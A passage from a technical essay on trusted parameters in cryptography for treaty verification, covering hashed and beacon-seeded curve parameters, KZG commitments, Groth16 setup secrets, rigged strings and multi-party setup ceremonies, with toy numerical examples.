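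Their remedy is to publish every prime together with the seed that produced it. The Digital Signature Standard includes a method for deriving a prime from a seed with a hash function, but publishing the seed is optional, and few people do. In September 2016 more than 900,000 web servers were using primes from a single internet standard that gives no seeds.

### Deriving parameters by hashing

Hashing works especially well for Pedersen's commitments. Let $c$ be any public string and $H$ a hash function whose outputs are elements of the group in which the scheme works. The parties set

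$$g = H(c, 0), \qquad h = H(c, 1),$$

and anyone can repeat the calculation. Some $t$ with $h = g^t$ still exists, but a designer who wants to know it must now solve a discrete logarithm like everybody else. Trying a different $c$ only produces a different unknown $t$, so it hardly matters who picks the string.

In the toy system modulo 23, squaring a hash output turns it into a power of 2. Outputs of 5 and 6 would give $g = 2$ and $h = 13$, the same numbers as before, but nobody would have chosen the exponent 7 to compute $h$. The value of $h$ must be derived directly from the hash output. A careless designer who used the output as an exponent, setting $h = g^{H(c,1)}$, would reveal the trapdoor to everyone, because anyone can compute the hash.

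This method protects less well against a rare weakness that only the designer knows about. If one elliptic curve in a million has such a weakness, the designer can't control the hash's output but can keep trying seeds until one produces a weak curve. Michael Scott raised this objection in 1999 against the curves that NIST was standardising. The NSA had produced them by hashing long seeds that it didn't explain. The standards called the curves "verifiably random", although anyone checking them could verify only that they came from the seeds.

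Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how little computation the search takes. They had no secret weakness to plant, so they used a visible stand-in, a curve coefficient beginning with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion tries. A cluster of 41 graphics cards took seven hours to find a seed for a 256-bit curve that had such a coefficient and passed all the public security tests.

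Designers usually respond to this suspicion with nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, which are constants they clearly could not have made up, such as the digits of $\pi$. SHA-256, for example, takes constants from the cube roots of small primes. In 2005 the German consortium Brainpool called the unexplained NIST seeds a "major issue" and published curves derived from $\pi$ and $e$.

### How many natural choices a designer has

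Nobody controls the digits of $\pi$, but the designer still decides to use $\pi$ and not $e$, and decides what to do with the digits. If a designer can choose among $N$ curves, and each is weak with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is weak is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N \approx 1 - e^{-N\varepsilon},$$

as Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, point out (they give the first expression). For a weakness that affects one curve in a million, about 693,000 choices make success as likely as not, and three million give a 95% chance.

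That sounds like far more freedom than any designer has. But Bernstein and colleagues went through the decisions in a procedure like Brainpool's and counted the options that they thought the public would accept:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which constant ($\pi$, $e$, $\sqrt{2}$, $\cos 1$ and so on, or a reciprocal) | about 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
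| Which version of the SHA-3 hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that numbers the attempts | 9 |
| Length of the hash input, and byte order | 12 |
| How to get the curve's second coefficient from the first seed | 8 |

These rounded figures multiply to about 880,000. The team reports that it ran through about $2^{20}$ procedures, or 1.05 million, in a few hours on a cluster. That many procedures would give a designer a 65% chance of finding a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million. If the designer also varied the prime and the shape of the curve, the number would exceed $2^{30}$ and success would be practically certain.

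One procedure from this search starts from $\cos 1$, uses the strongest version of SHA-3, and counts upwards until a curve passes the tests. It looks simpler than Brainpool's, yet the first coefficient of its curve contains the digits BADA55, which had about a 1 in 136,000 chance of appearing there. The team also published a second curve, derived from $e$, that contains the same digits, as evidence that they had chosen the digits before they searched.

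Some designers drop the constants and the hash and take the smallest coefficient that passes the security tests. This helps only somewhat. Bernstein and colleagues found 294,912 defensible variants of this rule, enough to give a malicious designer a one-in-four chance of getting the same weakness.

They also ran Brainpool's published procedure and found that it did not produce most of Brainpool's published curves. As far as they could tell, nobody had mentioned this in public, although a later specification quietly described a procedure that does work. The discrepancy seems accidental, but it suggests that few users check a derivation even when anyone could. Each party to a treaty should therefore have its own laboratory recompute the parameters before ratification.

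### Is there anything to find?

All of this assumes that a secret class of weak curves exists. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, doubts it. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he endorses an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that the class would have to be enormous for a seed search to hit it, and that researchers would surely have discovered such a class in 25 years. He adds that a weak seed would not give the NSA exclusive access, because anyone else who found the weakness could use it.

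Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, reply that researchers find weak curves by studying particular lines of attack, so the size of a class is a poor guide to whether anyone will notice it. They also describe a cleverer search that could find a curve in a far smaller class, of roughly $2^{64}$ curves instead of $2^{192}$ for a 256-bit prime. Koblitz and Menezes estimate that this search needs at least $2^{86}$ bit operations, which they say was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997. But Bernstein and Lange calculate that chips for that many operations would have cost about a tenth of the agency's annual budget.

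On this evidence a planted weakness in the NIST curves seems unlikely, but a rival government would have trouble ruling it out, and the NSA's own account hasn't helped. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who supplied the curves, said in emails published by Bernstein and Lange that his team had made the seeds by hashing a humorous message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and that nobody could remember the exact words. This contradicts the standards that describe the seeds as random. Solinas died in 2023. Valsorda and others have offered $12,288 for the missing phrases, but as of August 2024 Bernstein and Lange had not heard of anyone finding one.

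Finding a phrase would do little to allay suspicion. Bernstein and Lange count well over a billion plausible ways to write such a joke by varying the names, the punctuation and the position of the counter, so a dishonest designer could have searched through jokes as easily as through random seeds. Valsorda concedes that the phrase would not be a complete guarantee.

Most users have kept using the old curves anyway. NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023) adds new curves but still recommends the old ones, which by Valsorda's account secure much of the web.

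### Fixing the procedure before the draw

Two rivals can avoid this argument by agreeing on every detail of the procedure, including the hash function and the security tests, while the seed is still unknown. They then take the seed from a randomness beacon, a public source that releases random values at announced times. These values should be impossible to predict or steer beforehand, and anyone should be able to check them afterwards. Because the designer can no longer try a million seeds in search of weak parameters, a weakness that affects one seed in a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

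Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015), in *Trap Me If You Can*, proposed using national lotteries as the beacon. They combine several countries' draws into a seed, expand the seed with a fixed generator, and filter the output for a secure curve, which they call the Million Dollar Curve. They committed to the design and the seeding by publishing SHA-256 hashes of the files describing them.

Bernstein (2016), in a mailing-list message titled *Million Dollar Curve*, objected that insiders can rig lotteries. One insider had installed hidden software on the computer that drew the numbers for Hot Lotto, an American game, and won $14.3 million. Investigators caught him only because Iowa requires winners to identify themselves. A state that rigged a draw to influence a treaty would be harder to catch because it would have no prize to claim.

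Baignères and colleagues expected such criticism and answered that a cheat would have to rig several independent draws. That holds only if the draws happen at about the same time. Otherwise, whoever controls the last draw could see the other results first, compute the curve that each possible final result would produce, and choose the one they prefer. With 1,000 results to choose from, the chance of finding a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness rises to about one in a thousand. A right to demand a new draw would be dangerous for the same reason, so the agreement should say that the first valid result stands.

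The procedure also needs to be fully specified before the randomness is generated. Maxwell (2016), in the same *Million Dollar Curve* discussion, suggested first writing a document, with a known hash, that defines how the randomness will be used. Ideally, Maxwell wrote, this would include a program that turns any seed into finished software. Otherwise a designer who dislikes the result could find a technical reason to change the rules.

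Two states could also generate the seed themselves, without an outside beacon. Each picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, both states open them, and the hash of the two strings together becomes the seed. A state that chose its own string at random knows the seed is random, whatever the other state did. The state that opens second can compute the seed before opening its commitment, and refuse to open it if it dislikes the result. But the other state would see the refusal, and each refusal gives it only one more draw.

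### Ciphers that other states would not accept

A beacon can supply a number but not a whole cipher or hash function, which involves hundreds of design decisions. States have mostly had to judge one another's explanations of those decisions, and they have often been unconvinced.

In 2013 the NSA published two small ciphers, Simon and Speck, which the United States then proposed to ISO. Experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Nobody had broken the full ciphers, but the critics thought the NSA had explained its design choices poorly, and they remembered Dual EC. In 2018 ISO declined to add them to its standard for lightweight encryption, although it included them in a different standard for radio-frequency tags.

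Russia's hash function Streebog and its cipher Kuznyechik share an S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers had indicated that they found the table by a random search. In 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that it has a strong algebraic structure, mapping certain regular families of bytes onto other regular families. There are about $10^{507}$ possible tables, and the share with such a structure is so small that chance can't credibly explain it. Nobody has published an attack that uses the structure. Inspection can therefore sometimes show that an account of a constant's origin is false, even when it can't establish whether the constant is a trapdoor.

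China has its own national algorithms for signatures, hashing and encryption (SM2, SM3 and SM4), so it does not have to trust American constants. Other countries, however, have no better reason to trust the Chinese constants than the American ones. Fried and colleagues note that China and France both standardised elliptic curves without justifying the parameters.

The hash function is the hardest of these choices for two rivals to avoid, because they need one for their commitments, for deriving $g$ and $h$, and for mixing their random strings into a seed. Bernstein and colleagues observe that if one side had a back door in the hash function, hashing a seed would constrain that side no more than letting it choose a curve without explanation. China or Russia might refuse SHA-256 because the NSA designed it, and the United States would be unlikely to accept China's SM3 or Russia's Streebog.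 The obvious compromise is SHA-3, which a European team designed and which won a public competition where specialists from many countries spent years attacking the entries. NIST, a US agency, ran that competition, and a government that objects to this could insist on using one function from each side together.

A neutral choice is harder for the AI training design of Peigné and colleagues, which relies on the hash function Poseidon. Poseidon is much younger than SHA-3, so cryptanalysts have had less time to look for planted or accidental flaws in it.

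## Setup secrets in short zero-knowledge proofs

Hashing can generate Pedersen's $g$ and $h$ because the scheme needs no particular relation between the two numbers. The shortest zero-knowledge proofs need a long list of numbers linked by one secret exponent. Hashing cannot produce such a list, so these proofs need a trusted setup.

### Checking a polynomial at a hidden point

These proof systems turn records into polynomials. A state with 1,000 silos can encode its declaration as a polynomial $\phi$, with $\phi(317) = 1$ if silo 317 is full and 0 if it is empty. Rules about the records then become equations. Every entry is 0 or 1, for example, exactly when some polynomial $h$ satisfies

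$$\phi(x)^2 - \phi(x) = h(x)\,(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-1000).$$

The verifier can check this without seeing $\phi$ by comparing the two sides at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. The degree here is below 2,000, and a typical system has about $2^{255}$ points to choose from. But a prover who knew the point in advance could take any false $\phi$ and set $h$ to the constant that makes the two sides equal at that point.

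So the prover has to evaluate its polynomials at a point $\tau$ (tau) without knowing $\tau$. A powers-of-tau string makes this possible:

$$(g,\; g^{\tau},\; g^{\tau^2},\; \dots,\; g^{\tau^d}).$$

From these values a prover can compute $g^{\phi(\tau)}$ by raising each one to the matching coefficient of $\phi$ and multiplying the results. Finding $\tau$ would mean solving a discrete logarithm. Hashing could supply random group elements, but the exponent of the third would not be the square of the exponent of the second. According to Fuchsbauer's *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, nobody knows a way to create even the first three values without knowing $\tau$.

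The value $C = g^{\phi(\tau)}$ is a commitment to the whole polynomial. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced it in 2010 in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, and cryptographers call it a KZG commitment. The polynomial $x - a$ divides $\phi(x) - y$ exactly when $\phi(a) = y$, so to open the commitment at point $a$ with value $y$, the prover computes the quotient $q(x) = (\phi(x) - y)/(x - a)$ and publishes $\pi = g^{q(\tau)}$.

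The verifier now has to confirm that $\phi(\tau) - y = q(\tau)(\tau - a)$, although it sees these numbers only as exponents. Certain elliptic curves have a pairing, a function $e$ with $e(g^u, g^v) = e(g,g)^{uv}$, which lets anyone check one multiplication between hidden exponents. The check is

$$e(C/g^y,\; g) = e(\pi,\; g^{\tau}/g^{a}).$$

The commitment and the opening are each one group element no matter how many silos there are, whereas a Merkle opening grows with the number of silos.

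### Opening a full silo as empty

Suppose there are three silos, and the first and third are full. The polynomial $\phi(x) = (x-2)^2$ takes the values 1, 0 and 1. (A real prover would add a random value at a fourth point, so that nobody could test a guess about the contents.) This example again uses powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11, and sets $\tau = 5$. The string is $(2,\, 2^5,\, 2^{25})$, or (2, 9, 8). Since $\phi(5) = 9$, the commitment is $2^9 = 6$.

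To open silo 3 honestly, the prover computes $q(x) = x - 1$ and publishes $2^{5-1} = 16$. This toy group has no pairing, but the exponents are small enough to look up. The left side of the check gives $9 - 1 = 8$, and the right side gives $4 \cdot (5-3) = 8$.

A prover who knows that $\tau = 5$ can instead declare silo 3 empty. It needs a number $q$ with $q \cdot (5 - 3) = 9 - 0$ modulo 11, and 10 works because 20 leaves remainder 9. It publishes $2^{10} = 12$, and the verifier accepts. In general the forged opening is

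$$\pi' = (C/g^{y'})^{1/(\tau - a)},$$

which works for any value $y'$ and does not even require knowing $\phi$. The forgery leaves no mark. A prover who had honestly committed to $10x + 3$, a polynomial whose value at 3 is 0 modulo 11, would have published the same 6 and the same 12.

In many proof systems, the prover finishes by opening a few committed polynomials, and the verifier checks that the values fit an equation. Someone who knows $\tau$ can open them to any values that fit, so a state that knew $\tau$ could prove that it has at most 500 full silos when it has 501. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, concludes that knowledge of $\tau$ breaks binding, and therefore the soundness of every proof system built on these commitments.

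### One string per program, or one for all

The best-known system with a secret setup is Groth16, which Groth published in 2016 in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*. A proof is three group elements, about 200 bytes on a common curve, which Fuchsbauer says is one element more than the minimum for this type of proof. A circuit is a computation written out as additions and multiplications, and each setup works for only one circuit because the string mixes $\tau$ and four other secrets with the polynomials that describe that circuit. Any change to the treaty's checking program, even a bug fix, therefore requires a new string and new secrets.

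Written in exponents, the verifier's check is

$$ab = \alpha\beta + \gamma s + \delta c.$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the exponents of the three proof elements, $s$ depends on the public statement, and the Greek letters are the other four secrets. A forger who knows the secrets picks $a$ and $b$ at random and solves for $c$. An honest prover's $a$ and $b$ are also random, and the equation determines $c$. Forged and honest proofs therefore have the same distribution, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

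A universal setup produces a single string that works for all circuits up to some maximum size. PLONK, a universal system from 2019, has longer proofs in exchange. Wang and colleagues count 14 elements in each proof, instead of three.

Some strings are also updatable, meaning that anyone can mix in a new secret later. To do this, they pick a random $\Delta$ and raise the element containing $\tau^i$ to the power $\Delta^i$, as described on the web page *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*. With $\Delta = 3$, the toy string (2, 9, 8) becomes (2, 16, 9), whose hidden point is $5 \cdot 3 = 15$, or 4 modulo 11. Someone who knew the 5 but not the 3 no longer knows the trapdoor, and one honest update is enough to hide it from everyone.

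A state that distrusted an old string could therefore repair it, but only for future use. The old commitments do not work with the new string, so the prover has to commit again, and a prover who knew the old $\tau$ could switch its data when it does so. Committing to the records themselves with a Merkle root avoids this problem, because the root does not depend on $\tau$.

Wang and colleagues say that setups without secrets are safer, but that people accept the risk of setups with secrets because they give the smallest and fastest proofs. Size and speed matter on a blockchain, where thousands of computers check every proof. Two governments exchanging a few proofs a month have much less to gain, and could easily send even the much longer proof in Peigné and colleagues' design.

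### What a rigged string can reveal

A prover should not generate the string for its own proofs. In 2016, Bitcoin developers tried having the verifier generate it instead. A seller had solved a Sudoku puzzle, and a buyer wanted to pay only for a correct solution. The seller sent an encrypted solution with a zero-knowledge proof that it was correct, and the payment went through only if the seller released the key. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) quotes Greg Maxwell, who invented the protocol, as reasoning that the trusted setup was "no real limitation since the buyer can perform it".

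When asked about the seller's risk, Maxwell (2016) answered in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment* that a buyer who ran the setup could learn nothing from the proof. Maxwell called the secrecy information-theoretic, with a proviso about the implementation.

In *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues then extracted part of a solution from the seller's unmodified software without paying. In the Sudoku circuit, each possible digit of each cell has its own wire, which carries 1 if the cell holds that digit and 0 otherwise. The seller's program multiplies each wire's value by a matching element of the string and adds up the results. The malicious buyer sets almost all of those elements to zero, keeping only those for a single wire. One part of the proof is then zero if the wire carries 0, and a recognisable non-zero value if it carries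 1. A verifier could use the same method to learn whether silo 317 is full.

The software's author admitted in Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* that the program had assumed the string was well formed. The post also advises provers to verify their own proofs before sending them. The code already did this, which had stopped a simpler version of the attack but not this one, because the zeros satisfied all the verification equations.

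The first repair also failed. Campanelli and colleagues had proposed a quick version in which the seller checks only that certain elements of the string are not zero. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, altered a different element so that the seller's proof was valid only if a chosen wire carried 0. The buyer learned the wire's value from whether the proof passed. A seller who tested the proof first and withheld it if it failed would have revealed the same bit. Fuchsbauer concluded that the prover must check every element of the string. For the Sudoku program, this took over an hour, compared with one minute for the original protocol.

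### Which guarantees can survive together

Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, worked out what is possible in principle when an adversary chooses the string. Besides soundness and zero knowledge they considered a weaker form of secrecy, witness indistinguishability. It means that if several private inputs would make the statement true, the verifier cannot tell which one the prover used. This is worth nothing for a Sudoku with a single solution, but it can be worth a lot when many arrangements of missiles satisfy the same limit. Their main results are:

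| Guarantees with an honest string | Guarantees that remain with a rigged string | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Soundness | No |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if ordinary zero-knowledge proofs of this kind exist |

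The impossibility in the first row follows from the definition of zero knowledge. A proof system is zero-knowledge if a program, called a simulator, can produce convincing proofs without the private input. A verifier that could have produced such proofs alone learns nothing from a real one. The simulator's only advantage over a real prover is that it generates the string itself, together with a trapdoor.

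A dishonest prover could run the simulator, offer the resulting string as the treaty's parameters, and simulate a proof of a false statement. If the verifier accepts the proof, soundness has failed. If the verifier always rejects such proofs, it can decide any statement without a prover by running the simulator and checking the result. Simulated proofs of true statements pass, because nobody can distinguish them from real ones, and simulated proofs of false statements fail. Soundness and zero knowledge can therefore coexist only for statements that the verifier could decide unaided, which excludes the claim that at most 500 hidden entries are marked "full".

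No zero-knowledge proof of this kind can stay sound when the prover chooses the string, but the prover can be safe when the verifier chooses it (second row).

Bellare and colleagues demonstrated this with a special-purpose scheme whose proofs are not short. In 2017, another team achieved the same property with a modified Groth16, which adds two elements to the string for every multiplication in the circuit. Fuchsbauer then proved that unmodified Groth16 has the property if the prover first checks the string.

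Pairings make the check possible. In the toy string (2, 9, 8), the prover confirms that $e(8, 2) = e(9, 9)$. The exponents multiply to $3 \cdot 1$ and $5 \cdot 5$, which are equal modulo 11, so the third element does contain the square of $\tau$. A rigged string such as (2, 9, 1) fails because $0 \cdot 1$ does not equal 3. The prover repeats this for every power and runs similar tests on the elements that encode the circuit. If it tests many elements in one batch, checking the string can take less computation than making a single proof.

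A string with the right structure can still expose the prover's data. If the verifier chooses $\tau = 3$, the KZG commitment is $2^{\phi(3)}$, which is 2 if silo 3 is full and 1 if it is empty. Adding a random value at a fourth point would not hide this. The prover must therefore also check that $\tau$ is not one of the points that carry data, and the Groth16 check includes a test of this sort.

Once the string passes, proofs made from different private inputs for the same statement have exactly the same distribution. Fuchsbauer proves this without any unproven assumption. The guarantee is strong if the statement is about Pedersen commitments, because each one has a valid opening for every value. Every arrangement with at most 500 full silos is then a possible private input, and even a verifier with unlimited computing power could not tell from the proof which one is real.

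Full zero knowledge also requires the simulator to produce proofs efficiently, which it can do only with some of the secrets used to generate the rigged string. Fuchsbauer assumes that anyone who can produce $g$, $g^{\tau}$ and $g^{\tau^2}$ must know $\tau$. No experiment could confirm this assumption, but it provably holds against attackers who use only the ordinary group operations.

### Letting each verifier make its own string

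These results suggest an arrangement for two rival states. When state A proves something to state B, B generates the string and A checks it. They swap roles for proofs in the other direction. A cannot forge proofs because it does not know $\tau$, and B cannot extract secrets because its string passed A's check. B does not strictly have to destroy $\tau$, since B could use it only to deceive itself. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (Inselvini, 2019) relies on similar reasoning. In its system, the server that approves messages also generates the keys. The server could use the trapdoor only to forge its own approvals, which it can issue anyway.

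The arrangement removes the need for a neutral party, but B still has to keep $\tau$ away from A. If A's spies copied it, or A recovered it with a large quantum computer, A could forge proofs that B would accept. So B should still destroy $\tau$, and it has an incentive to guard the secret because a leak would harm B itself. B can issue a new string whenever it suspects a theft, although A would then have to prove its earlier declarations again.

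A's safety depends on its own software, so A should write a complete check and run it on every new string. The check uses only public information, so if B supplies a bad string and then complains that A has proved nothing, A can publish the string and other states can confirm that it fails the check.

Both states must also accept the same elliptic curve and pairing. Fuchsbauer worries that the risk has merely moved from the string to the curve. Bellare and colleagues answer that anyone can regenerate the curve by repeating a deterministic public procedure, but a string can't be regenerated once its secret has been discarded. The two states would still have to agree on that procedure.

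A should not use B's string to commit to its records. If A made KZG commitments with that string, B could open them to any values and claim that A had declared them. A Merkle root over the records avoids this problem too.

The size of the string could be a practical obstacle. A Groth16 string has at least three elements for every multiplication in the circuit, and B has to generate all of them and A has to check them. This would be infeasible if the circuit directly covered the arithmetic of an AI training run. But in Peigné and colleagues' design, Groth16 would only wrap the finished proof from the zkVM. The circuit would be the zkVM's verification program, which is far smaller and stays the same from one audit to the next.

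### A proof that convinces only one state

Since B may still know $\tau$, anyone else who sees A's proof has to consider that B might have forged it. B cannot remove this doubt by destroying $\tau$, because it cannot prove that it kept no copy. Wang and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to prove that digital data has been deleted, except with some theoretical schemes that use quantum computation.

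In a purely bilateral treaty this does little harm, because B is the only state that needs convincing. It may even make A more forthcoming. A might be willing to prove to B how many missiles it has in a region, but not want B to pass the proof on to a third state. If A leaves the proof unsigned, the third state would have only B's word for the number.

Public accusations are more complicated. Suppose B finds a 501st missile and wants to show the world that A lied. B must show both that A made the declaration and that it was false. A's signature on the declaration establishes the first without any zero-knowledge proof. The second requires other evidence, such as a satellite photograph.

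Suppose instead that B falsely announces that A never proved its compliance. A can publish the proof together with the string, which B should have signed when handing it over. Outsiders then have good reason to believe A, because only B was supposed to know $\tau$, and B had no motive to forge a proof in its rival's favour. B could reply that A must have stolen $\tau$, but B would then be admitting that it failed to protect the secret.

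The objection is most serious when outsiders suspect A and B of helping each other. If the two are allies, B could give $\tau$ to A, and a proof under B's string would be worthless to everyone else. In a treaty among 30 states, each state could publish its own string and require proofs made under it. Every declaration would then need 29 proofs, and a round in which all 30 states report would need 870. If only the outer Groth16 proof depends on the string, each state can make the computationally heavy inner proof once and wrap it 29 times, so the extra computation is probably tolerable.

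That still leaves out governments without the expertise to generate a string, states outside the treaty, and the public. An inspectorate could generate one string for them all, but they would then have to trust it not to give $\tau$ to a favoured state. To convince these audiences, the parties need to either jointly generate a string whose secret nobody knows or use a proof system that has no such secret.

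## Setup ceremonies with many participants

Several states can generate a powers-of-tau string together so that nobody learns $\tau$ unless all of them pool their secrets. Wang and colleagues distinguish the setup protocol, a mathematical specification of messages with a security proof, from the setup ceremony, the event at which people carry out the protocol with software, machines, witnesses and records. Cryptographers have analysed the protocols in detail, but organisers have improvised much of the ceremonies, and most of a treaty's difficulties would arise in the ceremony.

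### Passing the string along

The protocol is a chain of the updates that an updatable string allows. It starts from a string with no secret, in which $\tau = 1$ and every element is simply $g$. The participants take turns, and each mixes in a random number of its own and then erases it. After $n$ turns the hidden point is

$$\tau = \tau_1\,\tau_2 \cdots \tau_n.$$

Suppose delegations A, B and C do this with powers of 2 modulo 23, where exponents repeat every 11 steps. They start from (2, 2, 2). A picks 5 and gets (2, 9, 8), B picks 3 and gets (2, 16, 9), and C picks 2 and gets (2, 3, 6). The hidden point is $5 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 30$, or 8 modulo 11.

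Suppose that A and C are secretly allies and kept their numbers, but B erased its own. A and C know that $\tau$ is 10 times B's number. As B's number runs from 1 to 10, $\tau$ takes each value from 1 to 10 exactly once, so they can't rule out any value. They can also strip their own numbers from the final string, which leaves (2, 8, 6), the string B would have made alone. To find B's number from that string, they must solve a discrete logarithm, as any outsider would. One honest erasure therefore protects the string no matter how many other participants cheat, and seizing B's computer afterwards will not help them.

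### Three checks on every update

C could also cheat by ignoring B's string, picking 8 and publishing the powers of 8. The result would again be (2, 3, 6), but C would know $\tau$. Since the honest and dishonest strings are identical, C has to prove that it started from B's. B's second element was 16 and C's is 3, so C must show that it knows an $r$ with $16^r = 3$. An honest C knows that $r = 2$. To find $r$, a cheating C would have to divide 8 by the hidden point of B's string, which it does not know.

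The usual proof comes from Claus Schnorr. C picks a random $k$, publishes $16^k$, receives a challenge $v$, and answers with $z = k + vr$. Anyone can then check that

$$16^z = 16^k \cdot 3^v.$$

With $k = 4$ and $v = 6$, C publishes 9 and answers 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and both sides of the check equal 6. The random $k$ keeps the answer from revealing $r$. The challenge is a hash of the published values (the Fiat–Shamir transform), so no live exchange is needed and anyone can check the proof years later.

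*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lists two more checks. One uses pairings, as in the prover's check of a rigged string, to confirm that the elements are still successive powers of a single number. The other confirms that $r$ is not zero, because zero would wipe out every earlier contribution and leave a $\tau$ that everybody knows. If a participant fails a check or stops responding, the others can drop it and continue from the last valid string.

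### What the last participant can influence

C sees B's string before choosing its own number. It could try a million numbers and keep the one whose string begins with digits it likes. C would still not know $\tau$, but $\tau$ would no longer be fully random.

Designers have tried two remedies. In the first, all participants publish commitments to their contributions before anyone starts. Each commitment should fix the public value $g^{\tau_i}$, because opening a commitment to $\tau_i$ itself would disclose the secret. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, used this method in its first ceremony, Sprout, in 2016. According to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, the participants had to stay available and guard their hardware until the end, and a single departure would have aborted the ceremony.

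The second remedy is a final update with a value from a randomness beacon, which lets participants come, contribute and leave. Bowe (2018), in *Randomness Beacon*, proposed naming a future Bitcoin block in advance and hashing it about $2^{40}$ times in succession, rather than using a hash of the ceremony's own record, which the last participant could predict. Someone who produces blocks could discard an unwelcome one, but the hashing takes too long for them to find out in time which blocks are unwelcome. Zcash's second ceremony, Sapling, used $2^{42}$ repetitions, according to *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020).

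Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues proved in *Snarky Ceremonies* that nobody can forge proofs with a biased Groth16 string if each phase of the ceremony had at least one honest participant. The proof assumes that attackers use only the ordinary group operations and an idealised hash function. The bias also does not let C steal $\tau$ itself, unless C could already break any honest string without attending a ceremony. C knows its own number, so if a clever choice let it find the final $\tau$, C could divide by that number to obtain the hidden point of B's string.

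The beacon cannot keep $\tau$ secret if all the participants collude, because its value is public. If A, B and C pool their numbers, they know that $\tau$ was 8, and if the beacon then supplies 6, they know that it is now 48, or 4 modulo 11. Wang and colleagues' claim that a secure beacon keeps the protocol secure even if all the participants are malicious therefore cannot be true of the secrecy of $\tau$. Schnorr's proof stops a last participant from discarding everyone else's contributions. Bottinelli offers the beacon as the solution to this problem, but that participant could still find $\tau$ by multiplying their own number by the beacon's value. A state that wants protection from a ceremony has to take part or trust someone who did.

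### The second phase

A universal system such as PLONK needs only the string described so far. Groth16 needs a second phase for each circuit, in which the participants again take turns to build in another secret, $\delta$.

Taking part only in the second phase does not protect a state if the others colluded in the first. The verifier checks that $ab = \alpha\beta + \gamma s + \delta c$, and ceremonies usually fix $\gamma$ at 1. The second-phase string contains elements of the form $g^{N/\delta}$, where $N$ depends only on the circuit and the first-phase secrets. Someone who knows those secrets can compute $N$, take the $N$-th root to get $g^{1/\delta}$, and use it to construct the third proof element for any $a$ and $b$, all without learning $\delta$.

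### More than forty ceremonies

Wang and colleagues searched for every powers-of-tau ceremony they could find and counted more than 40, nearly all for blockchain projects. These are some of their figures:

| Ceremony | Contributions | Data per participant | Time per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash Sprout | 6 | 7 GB | 2 days |
| Zcash Sapling, first phase | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Zcash Sapling, second phase | 91 | 741 MB | 40 minutes |
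| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 80 | 97 GB | 24 hours |
| DeGate, second phase | 5 | 370 GB | 14 hours |
| RISC Zero, second phase | 238 | 3.5 GB | 25 minutes |
| Ethereum KZG | 141,416 | 7 MB | 3 minutes |

The number of participants depends heavily on the size of the string. Ethereum, a large blockchain, needed a short string that a laptop could update in minutes. DeGate, a trading platform, asked each participant to handle 370 gigabytes and had five participants. RISC Zero, a zkVM, is the most relevant example for an AI treaty because it wraps its long proofs in Groth16, as Peigné and colleagues suggest for their design.

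Wang and colleagues propose five properties of a good ceremony. It should be available, meaning it runs long enough for everyone to contribute and nobody can block it. It should be decentralised, with no central coordinator, and open to anyone who wants to join. It should also be persistent, meaning its records stay accessible, and transparent, meaning outsiders could write their own software from the documentation. None of the ceremonies had all five, and the main failure was a lack of decentralisation.

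A coordinator usually passes the strings along and checks them. The coordinator does not learn $\tau$, but can turn contributors away or leave, and may also choose the beacon. PSE, an Ethereum Foundation team, reports in its *Retrospective* (2025) that one person ran the Perpetual Powers of Tau by hand and that this person's departure caused difficulties. In *Powers-of-Tau to the People*, Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues (2022) replaced the coordinator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Each contribution cost $315 in fees, even for a string of about a thousand powers. Ng and colleagues cut the cost by having the program skip the full check and accept each update unless somebody proves it malformed. Their version handles about 33,000 powers, but the Perpetual string has up to 268 million.

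Records have also disappeared. In the table by Wang and colleagues, 15 of the 39 entries have no fully available transcript, and some projects lost even the final string. Without the intermediate strings, a participant cannot show that its contribution is part of the result, so a government would have to rely on its delegates' memories.

Even a complete transcript proves only that each update was well formed, since participants ordinarily cannot prove that they deleted a number. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer and one of the six Sprout participants, destroyed the computer on camera. CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* describes him in a gas mask, burning the components with a propane torch. Burning them could not prove that the secret had not leaked earlier. Todd had been sceptical of the ceremony beforehand, which Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* gives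 as a reason for inviting him.

### A ceremony for rival states

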